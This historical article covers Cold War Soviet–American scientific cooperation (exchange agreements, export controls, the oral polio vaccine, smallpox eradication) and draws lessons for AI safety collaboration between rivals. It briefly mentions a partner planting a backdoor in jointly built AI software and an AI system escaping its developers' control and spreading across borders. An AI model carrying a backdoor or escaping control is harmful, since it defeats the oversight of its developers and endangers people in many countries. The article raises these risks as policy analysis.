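# Soviet–American cooperation during the Cold War, from smallpox eradication to Apollo–Soyuz, and its lessons for AI safety

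## The rivalry and the rules for scientific exchange

The Cold War was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. The two governments armed against each other and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars. Over the same decades, American and Soviet scientists worked together on an oral polio vaccine and shared results on fusion power, both countries supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. The two countries even had limited dealings on the safety of nuclear weapons. People who work on AI policy have returned to this history because the United States and China are now rivals in AI, and an AI accident might affect more than one country.

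These projects differed in how closely the two sides worked together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) divides *cooperation* into two kinds, and its terms also suit the Cold War cases. In *coordination*, each side pursues an agreed goal separately. For example, 27 nations and the European Union affirmed shared aims in the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI without undertaking any joint work. In *collaboration*, the parties do the same work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise. A Soviet biochemist's five-month stay in an American laboratory, which a 1959 agreement allowed, would count as cooperation whether the visitor joined the hosts' experiments or went home to work on the same problem alone.

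### The Cold War in outline

The two countries had been allies against Germany and Japan. According to the Carnegie Moscow Center, the alliance turned into a confrontation within three years once the common enemy was gone, and it stayed "cold" because nuclear weapons had made open war too dangerous. Scientists on the two sides had little contact under Joseph Stalin, who died in March 1953. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed him, relaxed some of the repression at home (the "Thaw") and adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, meaning that the two systems would keep competing but without a war. The Thaw made room for scientists to work together, according to the history site Bunk, starting with polio researchers who visited each other's countries in 1956.

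Relations improved only unevenly after that. Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary in 1956, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. A treaty banning most nuclear tests followed in 1963, but relations then cooled again. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, the United States escalated its war in Vietnam, and the Soviet army invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968.

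Détente, the easing of tension from about 1969 to 1979, produced the first limits on long-range nuclear weapons and most of the formal science agreements. In their 1974 summit communiqué (reproduced by The American Presidency Project), the two governments called it an "imperative necessity" to make the improvement in relations irreversible. Détente ended five years later, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A period of renewed hostility followed, and in September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and set out to end the military confrontation, largely because he thought the Soviet economy needed it. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

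### The exchange agreement of 1958

In the mid-1950s, American scientists could not easily arrange visits to Moscow laboratories, and the CIA noted that those with Soviet invitations feared a stigma when they came home. A legal channel grew out of the 1955 Geneva summit, where Western leaders proposed wider contacts. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), the Soviets rejected the Western preference for arrangements among many countries but thought some of the proposals could work between two. President Eisenhower approved an expanded exchange policy in June 1956, but the Hungarian revolt stopped it a few months later.

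The final round of talks began on 28 October 1957, about three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. William Lacy of the State Department and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, signed the agreement on 27 January 1958. The Lacy–Zarubin agreement covered films, ballet companies, tourism and much else; only two of its fourteen sections dealt with scholarly visits and university exchanges. Roman Reinhardt, who teaches diplomacy in Moscow, thinks it worked because it was so specific. It set out how many medical scientists would travel, for how long and to which cities. Reinhardt takes his figures from a US Senate report of August 1959. By then the two countries had completed about 75 percent of the planned projects. In the first year, only 58 American scientists, professors and students went to the Soviet Union, and 54 Soviets went to the United States.

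The Soviet government mainly wanted technology from the deal, while the American government mainly wanted to get American culture and information to Soviet citizens. American officials therefore often held back approval of technical exchanges as a bargaining chip. In a Harris poll of December 1963, 69 percent of Americans approved of exchanging young scholars, but only 34 percent favoured exchanges of scientists and engineers, and 54 percent opposed them.

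At the Soviets' request, the 1958 agreement also provided for an exchange programme between the two countries' national academies of sciences. The academies settled its terms in July 1959, in a text that the National Research Council reprints. Each would send about 20 prominent scientists over two years to lecture and look at work in progress, and others for research stays of up to a year. The sending academy had to give three months' notice of the topics and institutions that interested its scientists. It paid salaries and international travel, while the host paid for lodging, medical care and laboratory materials. In wish lists attached to the agreement, the Soviets asked to see American work on automatic control, spectroscopic instruments and information theory, and the Americans asked to see Soviet work on probability theory, cosmic rays and high-pressure chemistry. Both asked to see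 work on the biochemistry of cancer, organ transplantation and the control of influenza.

The governments renegotiated the general agreement about every two years. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976) describes each round and suggests that the talks reflected overall relations between the two countries fairly well.

| Signed | How the talks went | Effect on the exchanges |
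| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1958 | Three months | First agreement |
| November 1959 | Two weeks | Considerable expansion |
| March 1962 | Five weeks | General increase of almost 15 percent |
| February 1964 | Seven weeks | Substantial cuts to academic programmes |
| March 1966 | – | Further decline |
| July 1968 | Soviet draft arrived eight months late | Further decline, though with new plans on pollution and weather control |
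| February 1970 | One week | Growth resumed |
| April 1972 | Quick and cordial | Most academic programmes steady, university teaching added |
| June 1973 | Finished well ahead of time | Slight growth |

Byrnes found that the number of people exchanged followed political events with a lag of about two years, and he concluded that the exchanges reflected relations between the two countries more than they changed them. In 1967, the year with the fewest academic exchanges, the number was 30 percent below the average of the previous nine years. In the later cases, *insulation* will mean the degree to which a joint project continues unharmed while its sponsors compete or quarrel elsewhere. By that measure, the programme was well insulated in that it survived political disputes, but they still affected its size.

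The series of general agreements on exchanges ran out in 1979, and Washington ended talks on a new one after the invasion of Afghanistan, according to a State Department paper of March 1984 in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* file. Krasnyak (2020) writes that the exchanges were never interrupted before the Soviet Union dissolved, but this is true only of people's travel, which continued in reduced numbers.

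### The science agreements of the 1970s

By the early 1970s the visits had become routine, and both leaderships wanted something larger to show for détente. At the Moscow summit of May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles whose eighth point called for agreements on "concrete cooperation" in science and technology. That summit and the Washington summit of June 1973 together produced eight agreements, covering the environment, medicine and public health, space (the basis for the Apollo–Soyuz docking), general science and technology, agriculture, the oceans, transport, and atomic energy, including fusion. Agreements on artificial hearts and on housing followed in June 1974. The National Research Council counts eleven agreements in all and says that for a few years they turned détente into activities people could see, as Henry Kissinger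 had intended when he promoted them.

The CIA's *Informal History* of the exchanges, written around 1974, describes these "bilaterals", as officials nicknamed them, as continuing projects, unlike the two-year lists of visits under the 1958 agreement. Each ran for five years, except the one on atomic energy, which ran for ten. Each also had an American agency in charge, such as NASA for space, so the State Department went from directing the exchanges to monitoring them. Each agreement had joint working groups, and these multiplied. The science and technology agreement alone had 12 or 13 topics, from microbiology to the use of computers in management, and one of them, energy, had eight or nine subtopics, each with its own working group.

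Before the 1958 agreement, officials argued for two and a half years over how to run exchanges safely. In 1972 and 1973 the leaders signed agreements first, and the agencies had to work out the safeguards afterwards. The CIA found this much harder, and its historian was not happy about it.

Seven of the separate agreements, however, were still in force in March 1984, more than four years after the general agreement had lapsed, and the health and environment agreements had been extended to 1987.

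### Clearance and export controls

American security officials treated each visit as a trade. The policy that Eisenhower approved in 1956 came with three safeguards: the intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed exchanges and collect information from Americans who took part, and the FBI would watch for spies. After a reorganisation in 1963, the State Department received two opinions on a proposed visit. The first was an intelligence opinion on how much the United States stood to learn compared with what it might give away. The second was a military security opinion on whether the itinerary would bring a Soviet visitor into contact with work under a Defense Department contract.

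The Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958) judged that the first twelve exchanges had brought the United States a "moderate net advantage". It counted a 1956 exchange on epidemiology as a gain, since the American delegation brought home vaccine samples and a good deal of information on Soviet medical research, although its hosts kept it out of military medical sites. It rated an exchange on public health about even. Another, in which the Soviets showed their peat processing and the Americans showed how they treated taconite, a low-grade iron ore, was rated a slight loss. The committee knew of no case in which a Soviet visitor had seen a classified project, but it recorded that one delegate had pocketed a tube part and that an American physicist believed a Soviet professor had learned as much on a visit as any ten American scientists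 could. These verdicts deserve some caution, because the committee could list what Americans had brought back but could mostly only guess at what the Soviets had learned.

In a memorandum of May 1958, which Carey (1958) passed to the head of the CIA in *East-West Exchange Program*, Lacy complained that the Justice Department had refused responsibility for watching exchange visitors. The CIA had also refused. That left the State Department to attach sponsors and interpreters to delegations, an arrangement Lacy called at best an "alarm system".

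Export law formed a second barrier. It reflected concern about *technology transfer*, the passing of useful technical knowledge or equipment to another country, whether intended or not. The Export Control Act of 1949, which the National Academies trace back to wartime restrictions, gave the government continuing power over sales to the Soviet Union and most other communist states. That same year, the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to agree on what none of them would sell. One of its three lists covered *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The law affected scientists because it also covered technical data, so in 1959 the Commerce Department joined the committee that reviewed exchanges.

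For years these controls dealt mainly with hardware and classified papers. In the late 1970s and early 1980s American officials also began to control conversations and laboratory visits, by refusing visas or restricting what hosts could discuss with Soviet guests. The Reagan administration's proposals included persuading universities to limit Soviet access to their research (Congressional Research Service, 1982). *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports the findings of a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a substantial amount of American technology, much of it of direct military use, and that Moscow had sometimes given exchange visitors intelligence assignments. But it found that universities and open science accounted for an insignificant part of the loss, and it warned that tighter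 controls would slow American research. It preferred to protect national security by staying ahead in research, which it called "security by accomplishment", rather than by secrecy.

### The question for AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI safety research* is technical work to find, measure and reduce the dangers of AI systems, for example by testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The Cold War cases may help answer whether rivals could share safety work on a technology they are racing to build.

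Cooperation on AI safety revives the old worry about technology transfer. Bucknall and colleagues note that some safety methods also make models perform better, an effect known as *capability spillover*. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They add that tests for weapons-related abilities can touch on national secrets, and that a partner could plant a hidden way in (a backdoor) in jointly built software. A Cold War official deciding whether to allow a visit to a steel plant would have recognised this kind of calculation, but the risk is greater with AI because a visitor to a laboratory might be able to take away something close to the technology itself.

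Soviet–American cooperation is often explained by a shared threat, which fits some cases much better than others. Disease threatened both populations. Both space programmes faced the danger of a crew stranded in orbit, but they had chosen to take that risk, and it endangered few lives. Both countries wanted the benefits of fusion, and the cost of the research made sharing it attractive, but there was no threat involved. With nuclear weapons, the danger was each side's own arsenal, so a country could gain from making its rival's weapons safer even if it got nothing back. AI could plausibly resemble any of these cases. A system that escaped its developers' control and spread across borders would be most like an epidemic, whereas one that worked as its owner intended might threaten only the other side.

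## The oral polio vaccine

Polio threatened both countries. The virus spreads through traces of faeces and mostly affects children. About one infection in 200 causes permanent paralysis, and 5 to 10 percent of paralysed patients die because their breathing muscles fail. The United States had 57,628 cases in 1952. Stalin's government had denied that the Soviet Union had a polio problem, but *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization* (Smirnova, 2023) reports 17,000 to 22,000 Soviet cases a year between 1955 and 1958. By then, American virologists had one working vaccine and were developing another.

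### Killed and live vaccines

Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh made the first polio vaccine by growing poliovirus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formalin. When a doctor injects the dead virus, the body makes antibodies that stop a later infection from reaching the nerves. After a trial with 1.3 million children, the US government licensed Salk's vaccine in April 1955. According to Franklin's *A Cold War vaccine*, within weeks a batch from Cutter Laboratories that still contained live virus had paralysed about 200 people and killed eleven.

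Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati thought a live virus would work better. He repeatedly passed each of the three types of poliovirus through monkey cells until he had strains that still multiplied in the human gut but rarely harmed the nerves. People could swallow this vaccine in a sweet or from a spoon. It produced immunity in the intestine, where the infection starts, and vaccinated children shed the weakened virus, which could immunise people around them. It was also far cheaper. Its Soviet supporters put the cost of three doses at 10 kopecks, against 4 roubles for the killed vaccine.

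Sabin needed very large trials partly because the weakened virus might regain its strength as it passed from person to person ("reversion") and paralyse people who had never taken the vaccine. Smirnova cites a later World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 cases of paralysis per million uses of the live vaccine. At that rate, a trial on 20,000 children would most likely find no cases. Protection was also hard to measure in a small trial. At the Soviet infection rate of 1957, which Franklin gives as 9.4 cases per 100,000 people, a group of 20,000 would have had only about two cases a year without the vaccine.

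Sabin had tested his strains on a few hundred people, including 30 volunteers in an Ohio prison, his own family and some neighbours. He could not test them much more widely in the United States. Millions of American children had already received Salk's vaccine, so a trial on them would have shown little about a new one, and the Cutter accident had made his sponsors wary of another mass trial. Vargha (2018), in *Sabin Saves the Day*, notes that two rival American developers of live vaccines, Hilary Koprowski and Herald Cox, also tested theirs abroad, in places including the Belgian Congo and Central America.

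### The visits and the strains

In early 1956 three Soviet virologists toured American polio laboratories: Mikhail Chumakov, who ran a new polio institute in Moscow; his wife and colleague Marina Voroshilova; and Anatoli Smorodintsev of Leningrad. They came mainly to learn how to make Salk's vaccine. American officials made them cross the country by train, and they needed special permission to see Salk because Pittsburgh was closed to Soviet visitors. Their hosts were convinced that at least one "doctor" in the group worked for the KGB, according to Scientific American's *Revealed*. Chumakov and Sabin got on well, although neither spoke much of the other's language.

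Sabin made the return visit in June 1956, after the FBI had interrogated him twice, and spent a month lecturing and promoting his vaccine. The Soviets had also invited Salk, but he declined. American officials expected something in return for their permission. Smirnova found that Sabin's correspondence mentions detailed reports for the Army on his talks with the Soviet visitors, and for the State Department on the Soviet laboratories he had seen.

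In Moscow, Sabin promised Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister, that he would send virus strains for Smorodintsev to test in Leningrad children's homes. In an early dispute over dual use, the Defense Department warned that the Soviets could use such material to make biological weapons, but the State Department approved the transfer. A strain bred to be harmless was presumably a poor starting point for a weapon, though the laboratory methods that went with it had wider uses.

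The strains went to Leningrad in late October 1956, the month of the Hungarian revolt and fifteen months before the Lacy–Zarubin agreement. The polio work therefore began with case-by-case permission rather than under a general treaty.

Larger shipments also needed an export licence from the Commerce Department. Letters quoted in UC Libraries' *The Albert B. Sabin Digitization Project* (2011) show that Sabin expected no difficulty with this when Czechoslovakia asked for his vaccine through the WHO in May 1958, because he had already shipped enough for 100,000 people to Smorodintsev. The licence arrived that September and covered 200,000 doses. When the Czechoslovak trial ran short in December, its organisers borrowed more from Smorodintsev. Chumakov had meanwhile asked Sabin for "the greatest possible amount", and Sabin sent him enough for 300,000 children.

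### From 67 children to 77 million people

Getting permission inside the Soviet Union was harder. Smorodintsev first got it in April 1957, for closed institutions in Leningrad where a dangerous virus would be easier to contain. He started with 67 children, and by July 1958 about 1,200 orphanage children had taken part. Smorodintsev told the Health Ministry that the vaccine was safe. That month George Dick, a virologist in Belfast, wrote to Sabin that Smorodintsev had mentioned a case of paralysis among the vaccinated children. Smorodintsev thought the child, who had arrived only five days before vaccination, might have brought the infection in. This was possible, but Smirnova suspects that officially recognizing the case could have ended the trials.

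A ministry committee argued over the risks in August 1958. One neurologist worried about cities without sewers, and another pointed out that the Americans were hesitating to run such trials. Smorodintsev and Chumakov took personal responsibility for the outcome, and could have lost their careers or their freedom if it went badly. The health minister of the Russian republic, the largest Soviet republic, still objected in December. His ministry had some reason to distrust Chumakov, because earlier that year a state laboratory had reported live virus in a batch of killed vaccine from Chumakov's institute. Chumakov disputed the finding, and repeat tests cleared the batch.

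Chumakov's son Konstantin told Scientific American that his father broke the deadlock by using a Kremlin telephone reserved for senior leaders to call Anastas Mikoyan, the Politburo member responsible for public health, who gave his spoken approval. Archival records suggest a messier process. Chumakov cabled Sabin on 19 December 1958 that he had all the permits, but in October 1959 he and Smorodintsev were complaining that an official had forbidden the vaccine's use in the Russian republic.

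Vaccination then expanded quickly. The plan was to vaccinate 100,000 people, but within four months more than 500,000 had taken the vaccine in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan, and by May 1959 the total exceeded two million. Mass vaccination had begun before the trials were over. The Soviet team's own account, *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961), puts the total at 15.2 million people in 1959 and more than 77 million in 1960, most of them between two months and 20 years old. Chumakov's institute made most of the vaccine from Sabin's strains, and about 95 percent of recipients took it in a sweet.

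### What the trials could show

The Soviet campaign had no placebo and no control group. Chumakov said its sole aim was to wipe out polio. Salk's American trial had randomly assigned children to vaccine or placebo, so researchers could attribute a difference between the groups to the vaccine. The Soviet evidence was falling case numbers and comparisons between regions. In areas that had used the live vaccine, the usual summer and autumn rise did not occur in 1960, while areas that had relied on Salk's vaccine saw no fundamental change in the epidemic's course. Regions can differ in other ways, and polio varies from year to year, but an effect this large is hard to explain without the vaccine.

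The trials were much weaker evidence on rare harms. If the live vaccine had paralysed even one child in a thousand, doctors would almost certainly have noticed. But at the WHO's later rate, the 1959 campaign would have caused about 20 to 50 cases of paralysis, counting each person once. In a country that had been recording about 20,000 polio cases a year, nobody could have picked these out without a comparison group. *Science Past from the issue of June 18, 1960*, in Science News, reports that Soviet scientists had found the vaccine "completely harmless", with no threat of reversion. The scientists were wrong, and their data could not have supported so strong a claim.

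An expert committee noted a further limit of the evidence in a report accompanying the US Surgeon General's statement of August 1960 (Burney, 1960, in *Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*). Most campaigns, the committee pointed out, had vaccinated nearly all susceptible people at once, or in seasons when polio spreads poorly, so the weakened virus had few chances to pass along a chain of people. The campaigns were good evidence for vaccinating the way the Soviets did, but were less informative about what would happen if American family doctors gave the vaccine to one child at a time.

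### Suspicion and outside review

Sabin complained that many Western scientists privately dismissed the results because they came from the Soviet Union. In the best-known attempt to settle the matter, the American polio expert John Paul suggested to both the WHO and Chumakov that Dorothy Horstmann, his colleague at Yale, inspect the trials. The WHO agreed to send her, acting as a *neutral host*, an international body through which rivals can work without either appearing to serve the other.

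Horstmann spent about six weeks in the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1959, visiting Moscow, Leningrad, Tashkent and Riga, and also went to Poland and Czechoslovakia. She found the laboratory work good, saw no reason to doubt the way the Soviets tracked polio cases, and judged the vaccine safe. She was more cautious about how well it worked, because many of the subjects had already had Salk's vaccine and little time had passed. Vargha highlights her argument that a medical service organised "almost on a military basis" was well suited to running and monitoring such a programme. Horstmann therefore saw the central control, which made Westerners suspicious, as a reason to trust the figures.

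The Science History Institute calls Horstmann's report "rather noncommittal", whereas Horstmann wrote in 1991 that it had paved the way for American trials and a licence. These accounts can both be true. She could check whether the Soviet laboratories and records were sound, which sceptics doubted, but she could not make up for the trials' lack of a comparison group.

Another check did not rely on Soviet records. When Smorodintsev claimed that putting the vaccine in sweets weakened it, Chumakov sent samples to Sabin and to Roderick Murray of the US National Institutes of Health, who confirmed its strength. Murray also chaired the committee that advised the Surgeon General.

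Some doubts remained after the review. At a conference in Washington in 1960, an American scientist questioned the Soviet data, and a Soviet delegate answered that "we in the Soviet Union love our children" as much as Americans love theirs. Franklin writes that the Soviet delegation received a standing ovation, but according to the Science History Institute, the Americans belittled the delegation's work.

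Some on the Soviet side were suspicious too. Domokos Boda, a Hungarian paediatrician whose memoir Vargha cites, went to Moscow to help his government choose a vaccine and met Soviet virologists who were firmly against Sabin's. They argued that Salk's must be safe and Sabin's dangerous, because the Americans had used only Salk's on their own people. A few suspected a plot to destroy a generation of Soviet children. Boda's delegation recommended Sabin's vaccine anyway and kept quiet about the dispute. Chumakov gave the vaccine to his own children and Smorodintsev to his granddaughter, as Sabin had to his daughters. So few cases had no statistical value, but they were a fairly good answer to the theory of a plot.

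In August 1960 the Surgeon General declared the live vaccine suitable for American use. His committee chose Sabin's strains over Koprowski's and Cox's, based on tests in monkeys, the risk of virus in the blood, and field experience. It accepted the type 3 strain with reservations, because that strain tended to change after passing through people. The full licence followed in 1962.

### What each side gained

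The Soviet Union got a cheap way to stop its epidemics without developing its own vaccine. In the 1960s it became the largest producer of Sabin's vaccine and sent millions of doses abroad. The United States got field evidence that would have been hard to collect at home, and then a vaccine that it used for about three decades. Sabin (1987) estimated in *Role of My Cooperation with Soviet Scientists in the Elimination of Polio* that over 20 years the oral vaccine had prevented about 5 million cases of lasting paralysis in temperate countries alone.

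The sharpest quarrel between the partners was over credit. In June 1959 the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* named Smorodintsev as the vaccine's creator and blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials. Sabin cabled Moscow to demand a correction, and Chumakov publicly disowned the article within days. A Soviet brochure of 1967 again left Sabin out, and he protested a second time. Chumakov received the Lenin Prize for the work in 1963 and wrote to Sabin that he regretted being unable to nominate him.

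A few scientists could run the project largely because little had to pass between the two countries. A small quantity of seed virus was enough to start production in Moscow. Sabin also shared his laboratory methods and extensive advice, but the Soviets made the vaccine and ran the trials themselves, so neither side had to open a secret facility or build anything jointly. The American government had to approve some trips and shipments. Once the strains were growing in Moscow, a quarrel could have ended the letters and visits, but Washington had no way to take the vaccine back. Vaccinating 15 million people in a year required more than the scientists' friendship, however. It required the Soviet health service, and Chumakov needed support from the top of the government to use it.

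## Smallpox eradication

Eradicating smallpox was a far larger effort than the polio trials. It took ten years of intensive field work in dozens of countries and about two billion donated doses of vaccine, most of them from the Soviet Union. The United States was the largest single donor of money. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Erez Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), and was still killing about two million a year in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

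### Why smallpox could be eradicated

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, spread directly from person to person, usually through close contact. Infected people first developed a fever and aches, then a few days later a rash that turned into pus-filled blisters. The most common form of the disease killed about a third of its victims. Survivors were immune for life, so the virus could persist only where it kept reaching people who had neither caught the disease nor been vaccinated.

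Smallpox had no animal host from which it could return. Nearly everyone without immunity who caught it developed a rash, and only people with symptoms could infect others, so health workers could find cases by checking people's skin. Polio is much harder to track because, as Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran the smallpox campaign from 1966, pointed out in the interview *Smallpox* (2008), many infected children are not paralysed and can spread it unnoticed.

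One dose of smallpox vaccine protected a person for ten years or more. The older liquid vaccine needed constant refrigeration, but a freeze-dried version lasted a month at 37 °C, so vaccinators could carry it to hot places that had no electricity.

Malaria, which WHO had been trying to eradicate since 1955, had none of these advantages. Mosquitoes carry it, so the campaign depended on killing them with the insecticide DDT, and the more DDT people sprayed, the more resistant the mosquitoes became.

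### The Soviet proposal

The Soviet Union and its allies had walked out of WHO in 1948, complaining that it spent too little in Eastern Europe. A Soviet delegation first returned to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in Minneapolis in 1958. There Viktor Zhdanov, the deputy health minister to whom Sabin had promised polio strains two years earlier, proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide within ten years. For his American hosts, Zhdanov opened with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, who had discovered the vaccine.

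The practical case for worldwide eradication was strong. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but travellers kept bringing it back, mainly from Afghanistan and Iran. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter in WHO's 1988 official history by Henderson and four colleagues, reports 537 Soviet cases between 1950 and 1957. Every country free of smallpox had to keep vaccinating its people as long as the disease survived elsewhere, and Zhdanov reasoned that a single worldwide campaign would cost less.

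Moscow had a political motive too. The United States paid for much of the malaria programme, in which the Soviets had no role, and Manela sees the smallpox proposal as an attempt to seize the initiative in international health. Soviet officials prepared the proposal in advance. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) found that they had shown a draft to supporters on WHO's staff three months before the vote.

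Zhdanov backed the proposal by offering 25 million doses of freeze-dried vaccine. Manela describes this as a yearly donation, but WHO's accounts show only one Soviet gift of that size between 1958 and 1966. The Soviet Union gave far more vaccine directly to individual countries. India alone was receiving about 100 million doses a year by 1963.

The American delegation showed little enthusiasm for eradication in 1958 and stayed silent in the 1959 debate, when the Assembly voted unanimously for it but set aside no special funds. Before Khrushchev visited the United States that September, American officials suggested in a briefing paper pointing to the malaria programme and welcoming Soviet support for it.

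### The lean years, 1959–66

WHO estimated in 1959 that vaccinating everyone in the affected countries would cost about $98 million, or ten cents a person. From 1960 to 1965, WHO and its regional office for the Americas spent between $76,000 and $188,000 a year on smallpox. For several years the only full-time smallpox staff were one medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division at headquarters had 28 professionals. Donated vaccine was hard to use because a WHO reference laboratory had to test samples from each batch. The laboratory waited until it had enough samples before testing them, so donors often heard nothing for 6 to 18 months.

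Soviet delegates complained about this almost every year. In 1965 one of them, M. A. Akhmeteli, told the Assembly that malaria eradication seemed to be WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox eradication "a foster child".

Bhattacharya and Campani object to histories that treat the years before 1967 as a mere prelude to American leadership. India ran pilot projects in one district of each state in 1960 and 1961 and then launched a national campaign, and East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) did much the same. Figures in the official history, which they criticise for neglecting the period, support them. In 1959 smallpox was endemic (circulating continuously) in 59 countries and territories with 1.73 billion people. By 1967 it was endemic in 31, with 1.08 billion people. WHO can take only part of the credit, because the difference of 650 million people is about the population of China, which eliminated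 smallpox around 1961, did not belong to WHO and told it almost nothing.

### Washington changes its mind

By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was clearly failing, and American disease specialists had begun to see smallpox as a better target. The Vietnam War was damaging the United States' reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted something to announce for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year. On 18 May 1965 the White House declared that the United States was ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".

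The pledge came with no money, but a plan soon followed. American agencies had been giving measles vaccine to countries in West Africa since 1961. Henderson, then at the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta, thought those countries could not afford to continue measles vaccination once the aid stopped, whereas a region that had got rid of smallpox might stay free of it. The CDC proposed combining measles vaccination with smallpox eradication, and in November 1965 the White House announced a programme for 18 countries in western and central Africa, later expanded to 20.

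American officials defended this sort of spending at home as part of the Cold War. Manela found a speech in the files of a Johnson aide that set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and argued that disease and poverty bred communism. Officials could therefore present American support for a Soviet proposal as cooperation when abroad and as competition with the Soviets when in Washington.

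Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was eager to pay for smallpox eradication through WHO. In May 1966 WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked the Assembly for $2.4 million for the first year of an intensified campaign. The Soviet Union backed a French motion that would have allowed about $1 million, and the United States proposed $1.4 million. Both motions failed, and Candau's budget passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed, largely with the support of developing countries. In the same debate Dmitry Venediktov, a Soviet delegate, promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year for three years, and the Soviet Union continued the donations until the campaign ended.

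### From mass vaccination to containment

The early plans relied on vaccinating nearly everyone. In 1959, WHO set a target of 80 percent of each population. When smallpox persisted in parts of India that had reported higher coverage, an expert committee raised the target to 100 percent. The Indian figures were misleading because vaccinators had counted failed vaccinations, vaccinated some people repeatedly and recorded people who did not exist. Candau, who knew the Amazon, thought even 80 percent was impossible there.

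The alternative was to look for cases ("surveillance") and vaccinate the people around each one ("containment", or ring vaccination). An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a traveller brings smallpox into a village of 500 people, in a district of 50,000 where hardly anyone is immune. Each patient infects four others on average, who fall ill about two weeks later. If nobody intervenes, there will be 4 new cases after two weeks, another 16 after four and another 64 after six.

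Now suppose someone reports the first case promptly. A team isolates the traveller, vaccinates close contacts, and then vaccinates the rest of the village. The vaccine usually works even a few days after exposure, so assume it stops three of the four new infections. The fourth person falls ill, but 90 percent of the villagers are now immune, so this patient infects 0.4 people on average instead of 4. Since each case now leads to less than one new case on average, the outbreak dies out, with about 0.7 further cases expected (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on). That makes two or three cases in all, and the team has used about 500 doses. Vaccinating 80 percent of the district would have taken 40,000 doses, and the virus could still have spread among the other 10,000 people if many of them lived close together.

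The intensified smallpox campaign depended on hearing about cases quickly. When it began, WHO staff thought governments were reporting at most 5 percent of cases, and they later decided the figure was closer to 1 percent.

In December 1966 William Foege, a CDC-trained doctor in eastern Nigeria, faced several outbreaks without enough vaccine or transport for a mass campaign, so his team vaccinated only around the outbreaks. This was the first big test of that strategy. By June 1967 the outbreaks had more or less stopped, although the team had vaccinated only about 750,000 of 12 million people. Some of the others were presumably already immune from earlier vaccination or illness, but a team using similar methods in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which had 50 million people, also stopped transmission within four or five months.

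Containment is older than the CDC, though American accounts often present it as a CDC invention. Alexander Langmuir of the CDC did develop the modern form of surveillance, but Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended the "Leicester system" of prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine. The English city of Leicester adopted it in the nineteenth century, when its people resisted compulsory vaccination. The Soviets left it out of their draft resolution, and WHO forgot about it for several years.

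The 1966 plan, which Henderson helped to write, made surveillance essential from the start but also projected 1.79 billion vaccinations over ten years. Henderson was therefore only half right when he said in the 2008 interview that it was a "myth" that the campaign began as a mass vaccination programme. Containment gradually became the main strategy as teams in the field saw how well it worked.

### The last cases

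The intensified campaign began on 1 January 1967. WHO later estimated that 10 to 15 million people a year were catching smallpox at the time. The American-supported programme eliminated the disease from western and central Africa by 1970. By 1973 Latin America and Indonesia were also free of it, and most of the remaining cases were in South Asia and Ethiopia.

In late 1973 WHO and the Indian government began searches that each covered every house in the country in seven to ten days. One state had been reporting about 500 cases a week, and its first search found 10,000. India recorded more cases in 1974 than in any of the previous twenty or so years, partly because the searches found cases that would have been missed before. Its last case came little more than a year after these early searches.

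Money remained short even when success was close. In February 1976, with the only known cases in Ethiopia, Henderson wrote that WHO could not pay for the work there beyond April or May. New donations, including $3 million from the US Agency for International Development, kept the work going. After the last case, in Somalia in 1977, searchers spent two more years looking for further cases. An international commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

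### Force in South Asia

Between 1973 and 1975, some American epidemiologists working for WHO in South Asia bullied local health officials and vaccinated people by force. Manela cites the case of Lawrence Brilliant, an American doctor whose team broke into a tribal leader's house in southern Bihar at night. The leader believed he had a religious duty to refuse, and the team vaccinated him after a violent struggle. Brilliant later published an account of the incident. A training manual used in India told containment teams to be persistent and to report people who refused to higher authorities.

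Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* reports that forced vaccination was uncommon, even in South Asia. It also reports that staff blamed superstition when people hesitated, though they offered vaccination at hours when ordinary workers could hardly come. A study in Dahomey (now Benin) and Togo found that traditional beliefs did not predict who would refuse. People who associated officials with taxes and conscription were suspicious of vaccinators too.

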